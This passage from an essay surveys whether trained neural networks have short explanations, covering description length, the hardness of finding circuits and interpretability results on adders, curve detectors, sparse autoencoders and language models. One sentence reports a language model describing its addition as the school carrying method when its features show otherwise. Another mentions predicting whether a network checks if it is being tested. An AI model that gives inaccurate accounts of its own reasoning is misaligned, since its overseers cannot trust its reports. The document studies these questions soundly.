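An explanation of a changing program goes out of date. If the household starts getting up at 8:00, an explanation that was complete and correct yesterday is now wrong. The account of how the thermostat learns, for example that it averages the last ten mornings, stays true.

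Fraudsters and spammers also respond to the rules used to catch them. A bank that published its exact rules would help fraudsters avoid them, and would then have to change the rules.

People can keep a changing program up to date by hand if they are willing to pay for the work, as DEC did with XCON. Change rules out a hand-written program only when it happens too fast for people to afford the updates.

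### Training costs less than writing rules

Suppose a small company wants software that forwards customers' emails to billing, repairs or sales. An employee could probably write adequate rules in a month, but training a program on 5,000 emails that staff have already sorted might take an afternoon. Shalev-Shwartz, in *Introduction To Machine Learning*, lists speed of development as one reason to use machine learning.

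Hinton compares the cost of computation with a programmer's pay but leaves out the cost of examples. The company already has emails that have been sorted, but often someone has to label the data. At ten seconds a picture, labelling the 1.3 million training pictures in ImageNet would take one person about 3,600 hours, or nearly two years of full-time work.

When cost is the only reason a program wasn't written by hand, there is no reason to think the task lacks a short explanation. Someone could have written the rules, but their time was better spent on other work. Whether writing the rules is worth the cost depends on the prices of computers, labelled examples and programmers' time, so it can change even if nobody learns more about the task.

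### Driving and translation

Most of the tasks engineers use machine learning for involve several of these reasons at once. For each reason, the table gives a simple example, then the parts of driving and translation it could apply to.

| Reason | Example task | Must a complete explanation be long? | In driving | In translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People can't say how they do it | Balancing a bicycle | No; someone may find a short rule later | Sensing that a pedestrian is about to step out | Hearing that a sentence sounds unnatural |
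| The program is long | Detecting card fraud | Yes, if every program that works is long | Rare events, such as a mattress on the road | Idioms and irregular words |
| Nobody has found the short program | Predicting the position of Mars in 1600 | No; someone may find it later | Perhaps merging into traffic | Perhaps parts of grammar |
| The task changes or differs between users | Heating different homes | This reason doesn't say, but the explanation goes out of date | Roadworks, and signs that vary between countries | New words and a client's preferred terms |
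| Training costs less | Forwarding a company's emails | This reason doesn't say | Writing rules for every city | Writing rules for every pair of languages |

Writing translation rules by hand takes a lot of work because a service that covers 100 languages has to translate in 100 × 99 = 9,900 directions. Programmers could avoid writing separate rules for each direction by translating everything through one intermediate language, but then each translation would combine the errors of two steps.

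Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David count driving among the skills that people can't describe well enough to program, and Dreyfus denied that complexity was the obstacle. Both seem right about judging what a pedestrian will do, but rare events are a separate problem. A driver can say what to do about a mattress on the road, a loose horse or a police officer waving traffic through a red light, but nobody can list all such events in advance.

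Other parts of driving need no learning. "Stop if the light is red" is a complete rule for ordinary traffic lights, and an engineer can write it by hand. Rules for deciding from the camera's pixels whether the light is red, and whether it applies to this lane, are much harder to write. An engineer could therefore explain briefly and completely why a driverless car stopped at a light it had recognised as red, but be unable to explain how the car recognised the light.

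## The argument that a learned solution has no short explanation

In a 2018 interview, Hinton imagined someone asking a network why it thought a picture contained a pedestrian. If there were simple rules for recognising pedestrians, he said, "it would have been a solved problem ages ago". Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and his co-author Laura Hiscott quote him in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). Written out in full, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

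1. An exact explanation of a learned program is precise enough to run, so someone could turn it into a program of about the same length that does the same task.
2. If a short program for the task existed, programmers would have found it.
3. Programmers tried for decades and did not find one.
4. Therefore the learned program has no short exact explanation.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. Programmers certainly tried and failed to write programs that recognise objects. People can still dispute whether every exact explanation converts into a program of similar length, and whether programmers would have found a short program if one existed.

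### Go, terabytes and loans

Lillicrap and Kording reach a similar conclusion by comparing tic-tac-toe with Go. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules never loses. Nobody knows a compact way to judge a position in Go. They think the rules of good Go play have a heavy tail, meaning that after you learn any small number of them, the rest could still improve your play a great deal. A single fact about Go also does little to narrow the possibilities. If a game lasts 800 moves with 100 reasonable choices at each move, there are 10^1600 possible games, and a fact that rules out half of them leaves 5 × 10^1599.

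Lillicrap and Kording also expect object recognition to have no short explanation, because the world is full of facts that don't follow from one another. Balloons are made of rubber or foil, children and clowns often hold them, and a famous song is about red ones. Someone who knew two of these facts couldn't work out the third. Lillicrap and Kording cite an estimate that people know about 30,000 kinds of object, and they suspect that people know a lot about each kind. But they are more cautious than Hinton, accepting that somebody may one day find a compact description of a trained network. They suggest that researchers might also look for a proof that none exists.

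Hendrycks and Hiscott note that the weights of the most advanced models take up terabytes. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability want an explanation that a person can hold in mind, perhaps a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte. Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that if a paragraph were enough, engineers could probably have built a far smaller model. They also warn that a summary of the main features would leave out edge cases, where the risks often are.

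*Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2019) describes a lender whose network uses 100 facts about each applicant. An explanation that included all 100 facts and every weight would be a copy of the network, and the applicant would learn nothing from it. An explanation that gave only the two most important facts would be inaccurate, because the other 98 also affected the decision.

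These arguments show that a paragraph is too short to explain a learned solution, but not that a book is too short. A paragraph is about a kilobyte, which is a billionth of a terabyte of weights, and there are many possible lengths in between. A megabyte of text is a book of about 500 pages. That is still a million times shorter than the weights, and people do learn the contents of such books.

### Measuring the shortest explanation

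Description length gives "short" a precise meaning: the length of the shortest program, in a fixed language, that produces a given behaviour. Changing the language changes every description length by at most a fixed amount, because a program in one language will run in another once you add a translator. A translator of 10,000 characters makes almost no difference to a description a billion characters long, but it is far longer than a one-paragraph explanation.

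A program of a few hundred characters can print the first million digits of π, even though the digits look random. Ordinary compression software can reduce a file of them only to a little under half its size. Someone who had just the file and the compression software would wrongly conclude that the digits had no short description.

A network's file size is also only an upper limit on its description length, because engineers often build networks with more weights than necessary. In another part of the 2018 interview, reproduced in ArtsJournal's *Should AI Learn How To Think More Like Human Brains?* (2018), Hinton suggested that the brain uses many connections to learn quickly rather than squeezing its knowledge into a few. Lillicrap and Kording report that researchers have compressed networks trained on ImageNet, but can't easily get below about 100,000 adjustable numbers. That figure reflects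 the methods people have tried, so the shortest description could be much shorter.

No program can calculate the description length of every file. Suppose somebody wrote one, and it was 100,000 bits long. You could add a few hundred bits of instructions to go through all possible files, shortest first, and print the first one with a description length of more than a million bits. There must be such a file, because there are too few short programs to produce every file. But the program that printed it would be only slightly longer than 100,000 bits. The file's description length would then be both above and below a million bits, which is impossible, so nobody can write the original program.

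Finding a short program proves that a short description exists, but failing to find one doesn't prove that there isn't one. You could avoid the problem in the proof by accepting only programs that finish within a minute, since you could then, in principle, try every program up to a certain length. But there are far too many programs to try, even if you only consider short ones.

Yampolskiy supports his case with a counting argument. There are fewer short files than long ones, so no method can shorten every file without losing information. Fewer than one file in a thousand can be shortened by more than 10 bits. But that proportion applies to files chosen at random, and training doesn't choose weights at random. English text, for example, compresses well even though it makes up a tiny fraction of all possible files. The counting argument shows that some possible networks have no short description,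 but it doesn't show whether a particular trained network is one of them.

### Where the length comes from

You can reproduce a network's weights exactly by running the same training code on the same data with the same random seed, the number that determines the starting weights and other random choices, provided the computer does the arithmetic in the same order. The code, data and seed together therefore describe the weights, so the shortest description of the weights can't be much longer than those three combined.

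The code and seed are short. A hundred lines of code take up about 4,000 bytes, not counting the general-purpose software that runs them, and a seed is a single number. Suppose the shortest description of an object recogniser's weights is 400,000 bytes, the size of 100,000 numbers at four bytes each. The code and seed can then supply only about 1% of that length, so the data must supply the rest. This is why Lillicrap and Kording say that most of the information in a working network comes from the world.

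They propose that researchers explain the objective, the architecture and the learning rule, which can be described briefly. They point out that published papers already do this, setting out these parts in a few equations and referring readers to the data without trying to explain it. Engineers who understand these parts can build a variant of the network for another task, whereas the weights alone are useful mainly for the task the network already does.

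This kind of explanation is true and useful, but it can't explain why a bank refused a particular loan applicant. Two banks could train models with the same code and objective on different records of past loans, and then refuse different people.

Lillicrap and Kording's main example of a skill that nobody can describe compactly is Go, but Go is harder to fit into this account. In 2017 the company DeepMind introduced AlphaZero, which learned Go from only the rules and generated all its training data by playing against itself. The training code, the rules of Go and a random seed therefore completely describe AlphaZero's tens of millions of weights, and they might come to a few thousand lines. By the strict definition, excellent Go play has a short description, and programmers wrote it.

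However, running this description means repeating the training, which took days on thousands of specialised processors. A player also wouldn't learn from the description why one move is better than another. A critic could therefore revise the claim to say that no program for the task is both short and quick to run. AlphaZero doesn't refute that version, but it does show that a short description can be a poor explanation, so description length measures only part of what people want from an explanation.

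### A task with a million rules

A calculation shows how a heavy tail affects a short explanation. Suppose a task needs a million rules, and each rule handles a different set of cases. The most useful rule has a value of 1, the next 1/2, the next 1/3, and so on down to 1/1,000,000. These values add up to about 14.4. The top ten rules add up to about 2.9, which is 20% of the total. The last column of the table gives the result if the values fall faster, as 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on.

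| Rules in the explanation | Share of total value if value falls as 1/rank | Share if value falls as 1/rank² |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20% | 94% |
| 750 | 50% | 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 68% | 99.99% |
| 237,000 | 90% | nearly 100% |

If there are a million rules and each rule's value is proportional to 1/rank, the top 750 cover half of the task, but reaching 90% takes more than 236,000 others. The remaining 763,000 rules each contribute very little, but together they account for the last tenth. In driving, that tenth might include rare cases such as a mattress in the road or a loose horse. Hendrycks and Hiscott fear that a summary would leave out this last tenth.

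If a rule's value falls as 1/rank², the top ten rules cover 94% of the task, and a short explanation leaves out little. The strength of the argument therefore depends on how quickly value falls, which someone would have to measure for each task. Lillicrap and Kording don't measure it for Go, and they say we can't know how many rules good play needs.

The calculation also assumes that an explanation has to list every rule separately. A multiplication table for the numbers from 1 to 1,000 has a million entries, but a child who has learned long multiplication can work them all out from the 81 products of the numbers 1 to 9. A long tail of rules needs a long explanation only if the rules have little in common, like the facts about balloons.

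### Explanations that rely on what the reader knows

"It's a cat if it has whiskers, pointed ears and slit-shaped pupils" is a short explanation that anyone can use. A programmer in 1990 couldn't have turned it into a short program, because nobody knew how to write the part that finds whiskers. The premise that an exact explanation converts into a program of about the same length is therefore true only if the computer and the reader start with the same concepts. People recognize whiskers using a visual system that took years to develop, which isn't counted in the length of the explanation.

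A programmer today could train separate detectors for whiskers, ears and pupils and combine them in a few lines of code. The program would look short, but the detectors' weights would be as hard to explain as the original network's. Adding new terms can make an explanation much shorter, but someone may then have to explain those terms. Often they need no explanation, as when a doctor asks why software marked a scan as cancerous and can already see the dark patch it points to.

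Physics offers some hope of finding such a vocabulary. Nobody can list the position of every molecule in a gas, but temperature and pressure are enough to predict a lot about it. Lillicrap and Kording doubt that this will work for brains, because each brain cell may be different and carry the effects of events long ago, whereas gas molecules are interchangeable and quickly lose the effects of past events. The same worry applies to a network if each weight stores something different, but less so if many weights jointly compute the same feature.

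### Searching again after training

Programmers who tried to write an object recogniser by hand had only the task to study. Someone who wants to explain a trained network has a working solution, and can run it on any input, change any weight and see what happens. The programmers' failure is therefore only weak evidence that a search for an explanation will fail too. Researchers have since worked out the exact method that a few small trained networks use.

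It can also be easier to check an answer than to find it. You might have to try dividing 8,051 by 23 different primes to find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to give it, but you can check the answer, 83 and 97, with one multiplication. In the same way, people may be able to confirm an explanation they couldn't have thought of, once a researcher or another program suggests it.

But a claim about everything a program does is harder to check than a multiplication. To confirm it, you have to show that no possible input is a counterexample. *Less Is Harder Than More* (Simas, 2026) proves that even checking whether an engineer can safely remove a single input from a program is coNP-complete when the program is written compactly. A method that did this quickly in every case would also give fast solutions to many problems for which computer scientists have never found one.

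Simas also tested a classifier of handwritten digits that divides each picture into 16 blocks and gives each block one of four values. On 510 pictures that hadn't been used in training, 11 blocks were enough to reproduce every decision. Across all 4^16 (about 4.3 billion) possible pictures, it took 15. An explanation based on only those 11 blocks would have fit all 510 pictures but been false in general. Most of the 4.3 billion pictures look nothing like digits, though, so the explanation might be good enough for a classifier that is only given digits.

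Simas could settle the question for all 4.3 billion pictures because the classifier was a decision tree, a program that applies a series of tests to its input. The tree sorted the pictures into a manageable number of groups, and every picture in a group got the same answer, so he could compare the groups instead of the pictures. The time needed to check an explanation therefore depends heavily on the program's structure as well as its size.

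### True answers that leave most of the program out

The critics' conclusion applies only to exact explanations. In *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?*, Sarkar (2022) accepts that explanations have to leave out more as models grow, because people can take in only so much information. But he points out that people also leave things out when they explain themselves. An employee who says she was late because her bus was cancelled has explained why she was late instead of on time, which is all her manager wanted to know, without describing how her brain controlled her legs.

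This also weakens the choice Yampolskiy offers between a copy of the lender's network and an inaccurate summary. The lender could tell an applicant, "We would have approved your loan if your income had been $5,000 higher." The network may use 100 facts and millions of weights, but that sentence is true if the network approves the same application with the higher income. The lender can check this by running the network once more.

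A true explanation can still mislead. Sarkar notes that people select an explanation from a huge number of causes, usually for a purpose. For example, a lender might prefer to mention only an applicant's income, even if a lower debt or a different postcode would also have changed the decision.

### Predicting a system without running it

*The limited upside of interpretability*, an essay posted online, makes a different argument against explaining learned systems, based on computational irreducibility. A system is computationally irreducible if the only way to find out what it will do is to run it. The Earth's orbit is not like this, because an astronomer can predict where the Earth will be in a million years without working out every position in between. The essay quotes ecologists who think that many ecosystems are irreducible, and argues that future advanced AI systems acting in complicated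 environments probably will be too.

An irreducible system can have a short description. Rule 30 builds each new row of black and white squares from the row above. The colour of a new square depends on three squares in that row: the one directly above it and the ones to the left and right of that. If the left square is black, the new square is black only when the other two are both white. If the left square is white, the new square is black when at least one of the other two is black. When only the middle square of the first row is black, nobody has found a quick way to predict the middle square of the millionth row without working through the earlier rows, though nobody has proved that there isn't one.

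A program can also be long to describe but quick to run. One that looks up the past tense of irregular English verbs needs a long list, but it finds each answer almost instantly. So we can't infer how long a program takes to run from the length of its description, or vice versa.

Irreducibility also has little bearing on whether people can explain a decision that a system has already made. The ecologists quoted in *The limited upside of interpretability* say that people can often explain an ecosystem's behaviour in hindsight even if they couldn't have predicted it. A bank that wants to explain a refusal can run its network again in a fraction of a second, so it doesn't need a shortcut.

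The essay raises a real problem for people who want to predict how an AI system will behave in a new situation, though its author expects some broad predictions to work. A commenter replied that nobody can predict AlphaZero's moves without running it, but someone who roughly understands how it works can predict that it will win. The commenter suggested that by examining a network's insides, researchers might be able to make similarly broad predictions, such as whether it checks if it is being tested. The author agreed that nobody could predict detailed behaviour, and remained fairly pessimistic about making predictions by examining a network's insides.

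### How hard it is to find a circuit

A short explanation may exist but take too long to find. *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2024) studies the search for the smallest circuit, meaning the smallest set of neurons that still gives the whole network's output when you remove the rest. A network of 300 neurons has about 2 × 10^90 sets of neurons, too many to try them all.

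They proved that the problem is NP-hard, whether the circuit has to match the network on one input or on every possible input. A method that always solved an NP-hard problem quickly could also be used to quickly solve thousands of other problems for which nobody has found a fast method. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists, but nobody has proved it.

One of their proofs uses the problem of finding a group of people who all know each other. Given a list of who knows whom in a town, they build a network with one neuron for each person, one for each pair of acquaintances and two more. They set the weights so that the network has a circuit of k(k−1)/2 + k + 2 neurons exactly when the town has a group of k people who all know each other. For a group of 10, that is 45 + 10 + 2 = 57 neurons. A fast way to tell whether the network has a circuit of a given size would therefore also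 be a fast way to tell whether the town has a group of a given size, and that problem is NP-hard.

Finding a circuit that is nearly the smallest is also hard. Adolfi and colleagues proved that, unless the usual assumptions about hard problems are wrong, no fast method can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest, or one as close to the smallest as you like in percentage terms. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) extended the analysis to many other questions about circuits and found that using networks with few layers doesn't generally make the search easy.

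These results are about the worst case. The proof uses a network whose weights encode a puzzle about acquaintances, and training might never produce a network like that. Adolfi and colleagues recognise that extra knowledge about a network's structure could make the search practical. They defend studying the worst case because researchers don't yet know what structure they can rely on, and because existing methods often give conflicting or inaccurate circuits. Worst-case analysis is a reasonable place to start, but it leaves open how long the search would take in a typical trained network.

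The search also becomes much easier if the circuit doesn't have to be the smallest. Suppose a network has 1,000 components. You could remove the first 500 and test whether the rest still give the right output. If they do, you try removing 750, and if not, 250. After about ten tests, you find a point where removing one more component breaks the circuit. Adolfi and colleagues call such a circuit quasi-minimal. At least one of its components is essential, but it may include many that aren't.

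A more careful method tries removing components one at a time until every remaining one is essential. With 1,000 components, this could take up to about a million tests, and the remaining set can still be far too large. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) gives an example with two inputs, A and B, each 0 or 1. Six components compute B, A, A, "A and B differ", "A and B differ", and a constant 0. The network outputs 1 if an odd number of components are 1. The two copies of A cancel out, as do the two copies of "A and B differ", so the output always equals B.

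If you remove components one at a time, you can remove only the constant 0, because removing any one of the other five changes the output. Yet the single component that computes B would have been enough. One copy of A and one copy of "A and B differ" would also have been enough, since together they give B. Both smaller circuits are correct, but they suggest different accounts of how the network gets its answer, because the first copies B and the second works it out indirectly.

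Hadad and colleagues also found circuits in image-recognition networks that provably match the whole network, to within a set tolerance, throughout a range of inputs. Circuits from methods that test only sample inputs sometimes stopped matching after tiny changes to a picture. Each test for a provable match takes a lot of computation, so the number of tests matters.

*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) describes CircuitLasso, a method that requires computation roughly proportional to the square of the number of places it examines in the network. That is far less than trying every set of neurons would require. This result doesn't contradict the hardness results, because CircuitLasso estimates which neurons influence which others and doesn't guarantee the smallest circuit. Someone still has to work out what the neurons in the resulting circuit compute.

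## What has been read out of trained networks

To test an explanation of part of a network, researchers can run the explanation in place of that part and see whether the network still gives the same answers. They can also measure how much of the network's behaviour the explanation covers. The explanations that do best on both tests describe small networks, most of which learned tasks that a programmer could already code in a few lines.

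### Addition on a clock face

Modular addition with modulus 7 uses only the numbers 0 to 6 and starts again at 0 after 6, so 3 + 5 = 1. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer to do this with modulus 113. A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence of words or symbols and uses attention to pass information between positions. Language models are large transformers, but this one had a single layer with 512 hidden units. The researchers trained it on 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, and it eventually got nearly all the other pairs right.

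They found that the network turns numbers into angles. With modulus 7, for example, each number a would sit on a circle at an angle of 2πa/7, where 2π is a full turn. Adding 3 and 5 means going three sevenths of the way round and then another five sevenths, which ends at the same place as 1. The network would score each possible answer c by cos(2π(8−c)/7), which is largest when c is 1.

| Possible answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
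|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |

The network uses a rule from trigonometry, cos(x+y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y, to evaluate this formula without first adding 3 and 5 to get the 8. The cosine and sine are −0.90 and 0.43 for 3, and −0.22 and −0.97 for 5. The rule gives (−0.90)(−0.22) − (0.43)(−0.97) = 0.62, which is the cosine for the number 1. A similar rule gives the sine, and a weighted sum of the two gives the score for each answer.

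With modulus 113, neighbouring numbers are so close together on the circle that the right answer would score 1 and the answers next to it 0.998. The network therefore does the calculation five times and adds up the scores. Each calculation places the number a at an angle of 2πka/113, using a different value of k (14, 35, 41, 42 or 52). If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong answer about 2.6.

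Nanda and colleagues tested this explanation by replacing the network's scores with a weighted sum of five cosines, which has only five numbers to fit. The sum accounted for 95% of the variation in the original scores, and the error on new pairs fell to about a fifth of its original value. Removing any one of the five frequencies made the error much larger, while keeping only those five reduced it by 70%. In another test, they replaced 433 of the 512 hidden units with simple formulas, and the error rose by only 3%. They had no such formula for the other 79 units and left them unchanged.

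At first the network memorised its training pairs and got most new pairs wrong. Its accuracy on new pairs rose only after about 10,000 rounds of training, but by tracking the five frequencies the researchers could see the trigonometric method forming from about round 1,400.

This explanation can be run as a program, but it doesn't answer the critics well, because any programmer can write modular addition in one line. The researchers also had the help of trigonometric rules that mathematicians had worked out long before. According to *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024), exact analysis is harder for other kinds of modular arithmetic, since some have no known formula of this sort. For those, researchers measured how strongly the weights concentrate on a few frequencies. This measure can show that a network uses waves, but nobody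 could run it in place of the network.

Researchers have found suitable formulas for some other tasks. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extends the method to operations such as combining two ways of shuffling a set of objects. According to the paper, the network represents each shuffle as a grid of numbers and multiplies the grids, much as a network that adds numbers represents each number as an angle and adds the angles.

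Networks that give the same answers may use different methods. Zhong and colleagues found in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) that changing a network's design and training settings could change how it adds. Some networks average the two numbers' positions on the circle instead of adding their angles. With modulus 7, the average of 3 and 5 points at 205.7 degrees. Doubling that gives 411.4 degrees, which is 51.4 degrees past a full turn, the position of the number 1. When the two numbers are almost opposite each other, their average is close to the centre of the circle, so the network's scores are weaker for those pairs.

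*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews these differences and proposes that one more abstract algorithm underlies them all. The proposal may be right, but a description that covers more networks explains less about each one. Theory has also lagged behind. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) still called it challenging to fully understand how a transformer adds. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) addresses how a simpler network, without attention, combines its waves and why training produces them.

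Outsiders have also recovered a secret rule from a small image network that had learned to use it to sort pictures of handwritten digits into two groups. The puzzle's creators gave a few hints. *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges* describes how a team worked out the rule, which the team says has been confirmed. The rule fully explains the labels but not the network, which was right on only 95.58% of test pictures and so departs from the rule about one time in 23.

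### Curves in photographs

InceptionV1 is a Google network that recognises objects in photographs, a task that nobody could program by hand. In an early layer, ten of its units respond to curves, each at a different orientation. *Curve Detectors* gives two reasons for studying these units. Curves are only slightly more complicated than edges, which most researchers agree such networks detect, and it is easy to draw artificial curves to test the units with.

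Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Curve Circuits*, worked out how the network builds these units. The first layer detects edges. Later layers combine edges into short lines, then lines into gentle curves. A curve unit has positive weights for the lines that run along its curve. The circuit has about 50,000 weights, but its description is short because the ten units are nearly copies of one another, rotated to different angles, so an explanation of one mostly explains the others.

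The researchers then used this description to rebuild the circuit. *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* (Olah, 2020) describes a small Python program that fills in the weights of hundreds of units over five layers. One of the researchers chose these weights without looking at the original ones. The hand-built units responded to artificial curves of many sizes and orientations in roughly the same way as the trained units. *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* adds that the team put the rebuilt section into a working network. But the rebuilt units handled colours and textures less well. The researchers' explanation therefore covers how the network detects the shape of a curve, but leaves out much of what makes the detection reliable in real photographs.

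Programmers could already write programs that detect edges and curves, but not the steps from curves to whiskers and from whiskers to a cat. Olah's team found some later circuits, and when they removed a unit for heads and necks facing right, the network began to misclassify animals that faced right. That is good evidence about what the unit does, but much less than rebuilding it by hand.

The list of ten units also turned out to be incomplete. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reported curve features at orientations for which the network has no single unit. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) treats the ten units and these later features as fragments of one larger feature, which stays active for curves at every orientation and represents the angle as a position on a circle. So by 2026 researchers had three ways of dividing this part of the network.

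*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers shouldn't expect to find one true way to divide a network into parts. Biologists choose whether to study organs, cells or molecules according to what they want to know. Similarly, someone who wants to turn off a network's response to curves at 30 degrees may find a narrow feature more convenient than the circle. But all of these divisions should still lead to the same predictions about what the network will do, and researchers can test that.

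### Hand-set and trained adders

People can compare a network built by hand with one trained for the same task. The computer scientist Papailiopoulos maintains a public ranking of the smallest transformers that add two 10-digit numbers. Each entry must get at least 99% of 10,000 random sums right. The ranking has one list for networks whose weights someone worked out and another for networks that got their weights from a general training method.

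The ranking began when he asked two AI coding agents to train the smallest network they could. Claude Code's had 6,080 weights and Codex's had 1,644. Other people then made much smaller ones. By April 2026 the smallest trained network on the list had 62 weights, and the smallest with hand-set weights had 10. *MicroAdder* (Zarechnev, 2026) reports a trained network with 57 weights that got all 10,010 test sums right.

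Zarechnev calls the difference between the two lists the discoverability gap, meaning the extra size needed when training has to find a solution that isn't known in advance. He calculated that his trained network was only 1.43 times as large, because the hand-set networks he used for comparison had 36 to 40 weights. It is 5.7 times as large as the 10-weight network. The gap compares only the smallest networks found so far by each method, so it can grow or shrink as people find smaller ones.

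The small numbers also somewhat understate the description lengths. The rules count a weight once even if the network uses it in several places, and they don't count fixed patterns that mark the position of each digit. Many of the designs use patterns that repeat every 11 or 19 positions, which a person or an AI system had to choose. Much of the knowledge about addition is therefore in the architecture. Even so, the fall from 6,080 weights to 57 shows how far a trained network's size can exceed its description length.

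Zarechnev lists the purpose of all 57 weights in his network. Three place the digits 0 to 9 along an arc of a circle, about 7.7 degrees apart. Another 12 help the network find the right digits to add, and 10 belong to two hidden units that detect when to carry a 1. Training failed with only one such unit.

The carry is the hard part, because in a sum such as 9,999,999,999 + 1 it passes through every digit. Zarechnev writes in his introduction that a network like this has to work out the carry from the digits of the two original numbers. Later he writes that when he forced the network to reuse weights, training found a different mechanism, which passes the carry along through the digits already written. He may be describing different versions of the network, but a reader who knows the value and purpose of all 57 weights still can't be sure how the network carries. *Understanding Addition in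 Transformers* goes further with a larger adding network, tracing a separate calculation for each digit and explaining the network's large errors on a rare kind of sum.

Papailiopoulos also tried a harder task, which he described in his blog post *Can You Train a Computer?* (published as dimitrisp). He wanted a transformer to run programs in a language with only one instruction. The instruction subtracts one number in memory from another and, if the result is zero or less, jumps to a different place in the program. Repeating this instruction is enough to do any calculation that fits in memory.

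In 2023 he and his colleagues had set the weights of such a transformer by hand, and they could explain each of its nine layers. The first read the current instruction, the second fetched the two numbers, the middle ones subtracted and stored the result, and the last ones determined which instruction to run next. He later worked with Claude Code to train a transformer with 4.9 million weights, using only examples of single steps. It passed more than 99.5% of about 800 tests on programs it hadn't been trained to run, including one that took 61 steps to find the square root of 100. Almost all of its mistakes came from miscopying a number that should have stayed the same.

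The one-instruction rule could replace this trained network and give the same output nearly every time. It explains what the network has learned to do but not how its 4.9 million weights do it, whereas the account of the nine-layer network explains both.

### Features in language models

Nobody could write a short program for most of what a language model does, so language models test the critics' argument much better than addition does. They are also harder to study, because one hidden unit often responds to several unrelated things, which makes the unit difficult to name.

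A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to separate these meanings. It represents the activity of one layer as a combination of a few features, chosen from thousands or millions of possible ones, and then rebuilds the activity from those few. Researchers name a feature by looking at the text that activates it, which might be mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge or errors in computer code.

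Researchers can replace a layer's activity with a version rebuilt from the features. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI did this with GPT-4, using 16 million features. GPT-4 then predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computation, so the features missed much of what the layer does. Even a perfect reconstruction would have left researchers to explain how the model uses the features.

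In March 2025, Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind published *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks*, which compared two ways of detecting harmful requests from a model's internal activity. One detector used a weighted sum of the raw activity, and the other used a weighted sum of a small number of features from a sparse autoencoder. With about 20 features, the second detector did well on requests similar to its training data. It did clearly worse on unfamiliar kinds of request, while the raw-activity detector remained almost perfect.

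The team decided to give sparse autoencoders a lower priority, which fits Hendrycks and Hiscott's view that the field has little to show for its work. The result is strong evidence against using sparse autoencoders to detect harmful requests, since a simpler method did better. But the team knew in advance what it was looking for. Features may be more useful to someone who doesn't, which the experiment didn't test.

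Anthropic's attribution graphs are an attempt to explain what a model does with its features. Jack Lindsey and colleagues applied them to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They trained a replacement, made of 30 million features, for some of the model's layers. Then they ran one prompt and calculated how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the answer. They removed the features that contributed little and grouped similar ones. To check the resulting diagram, they turned features up or down in the original model and looked at how its answer changed.

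Researchers asked a language model to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. In a graph of the model's computation, features for Dallas led to features for Texas. These combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

Another graph showed how the model added 36 and 59. One group of features represented an approximate total, around 92, and another represented the last digit, 5, computed from the 6 and the 9. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, its answer described the school method of carrying the 1. Lipton warned about post hoc explanations like this, which are plausible but don't match the mechanism.

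Lindsey and colleagues estimated that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This number depends on which prompts they chose and what satisfied them, so it doesn't mean they could explain a quarter of the model's behaviour. Even a good graph covers only one prompt, and it doesn't explain why the model attends to particular earlier words. For each prompt, the researchers also add a correction for whatever the features miss. In a companion paper, Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues replaced a smaller model's layers with the features and left out the corrections. The resulting model chose the same next word as the original about half the time.

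Some of the more complete accounts are of narrow skills that a model uses again and again. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2025), Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in text of fixed width. The model has to keep count of the characters on the current line, although it receives text as words and pieces of words instead of single characters. The researchers found that it represents the count as a position along a curve, and the width of the line in a similar way. Attention compares the two positions to estimate how much room is left, and the model starts a new line if the next word won't fit. The curve looks a lot like the circle in modular addition. Line breaking is also like modular addition in that any programmer could write a program to do it.

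### Circuits that run alone

Another approach is to train a model to be easier to read. Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, published in November 2025. During training, they forced most of the weights to be zero, so that each unit had only a few connections. For each of 20 simple tasks in Python code, they then searched for the smallest part of the model that could still do the task with everything else held at its average value.

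In one task the model has to close a piece of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit uses two hidden units. The first responds to any quotation mark, and the second distinguishes single from double ones. Attention then finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end. A person can follow every step, and the circuit does the task with the rest of the model switched off. In a bracket-counting task, the researchers saw that the circuit averaged over the preceding text. They correctly predicted that a long enough text would dilute the signal and cause a mistake.

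Circuits in these models were about 16 times smaller than circuits in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. But the models took 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of similar ability, and the researchers found it hard to go beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits simple. These are also new models built for study, so the work doesn't explain the language models people use.

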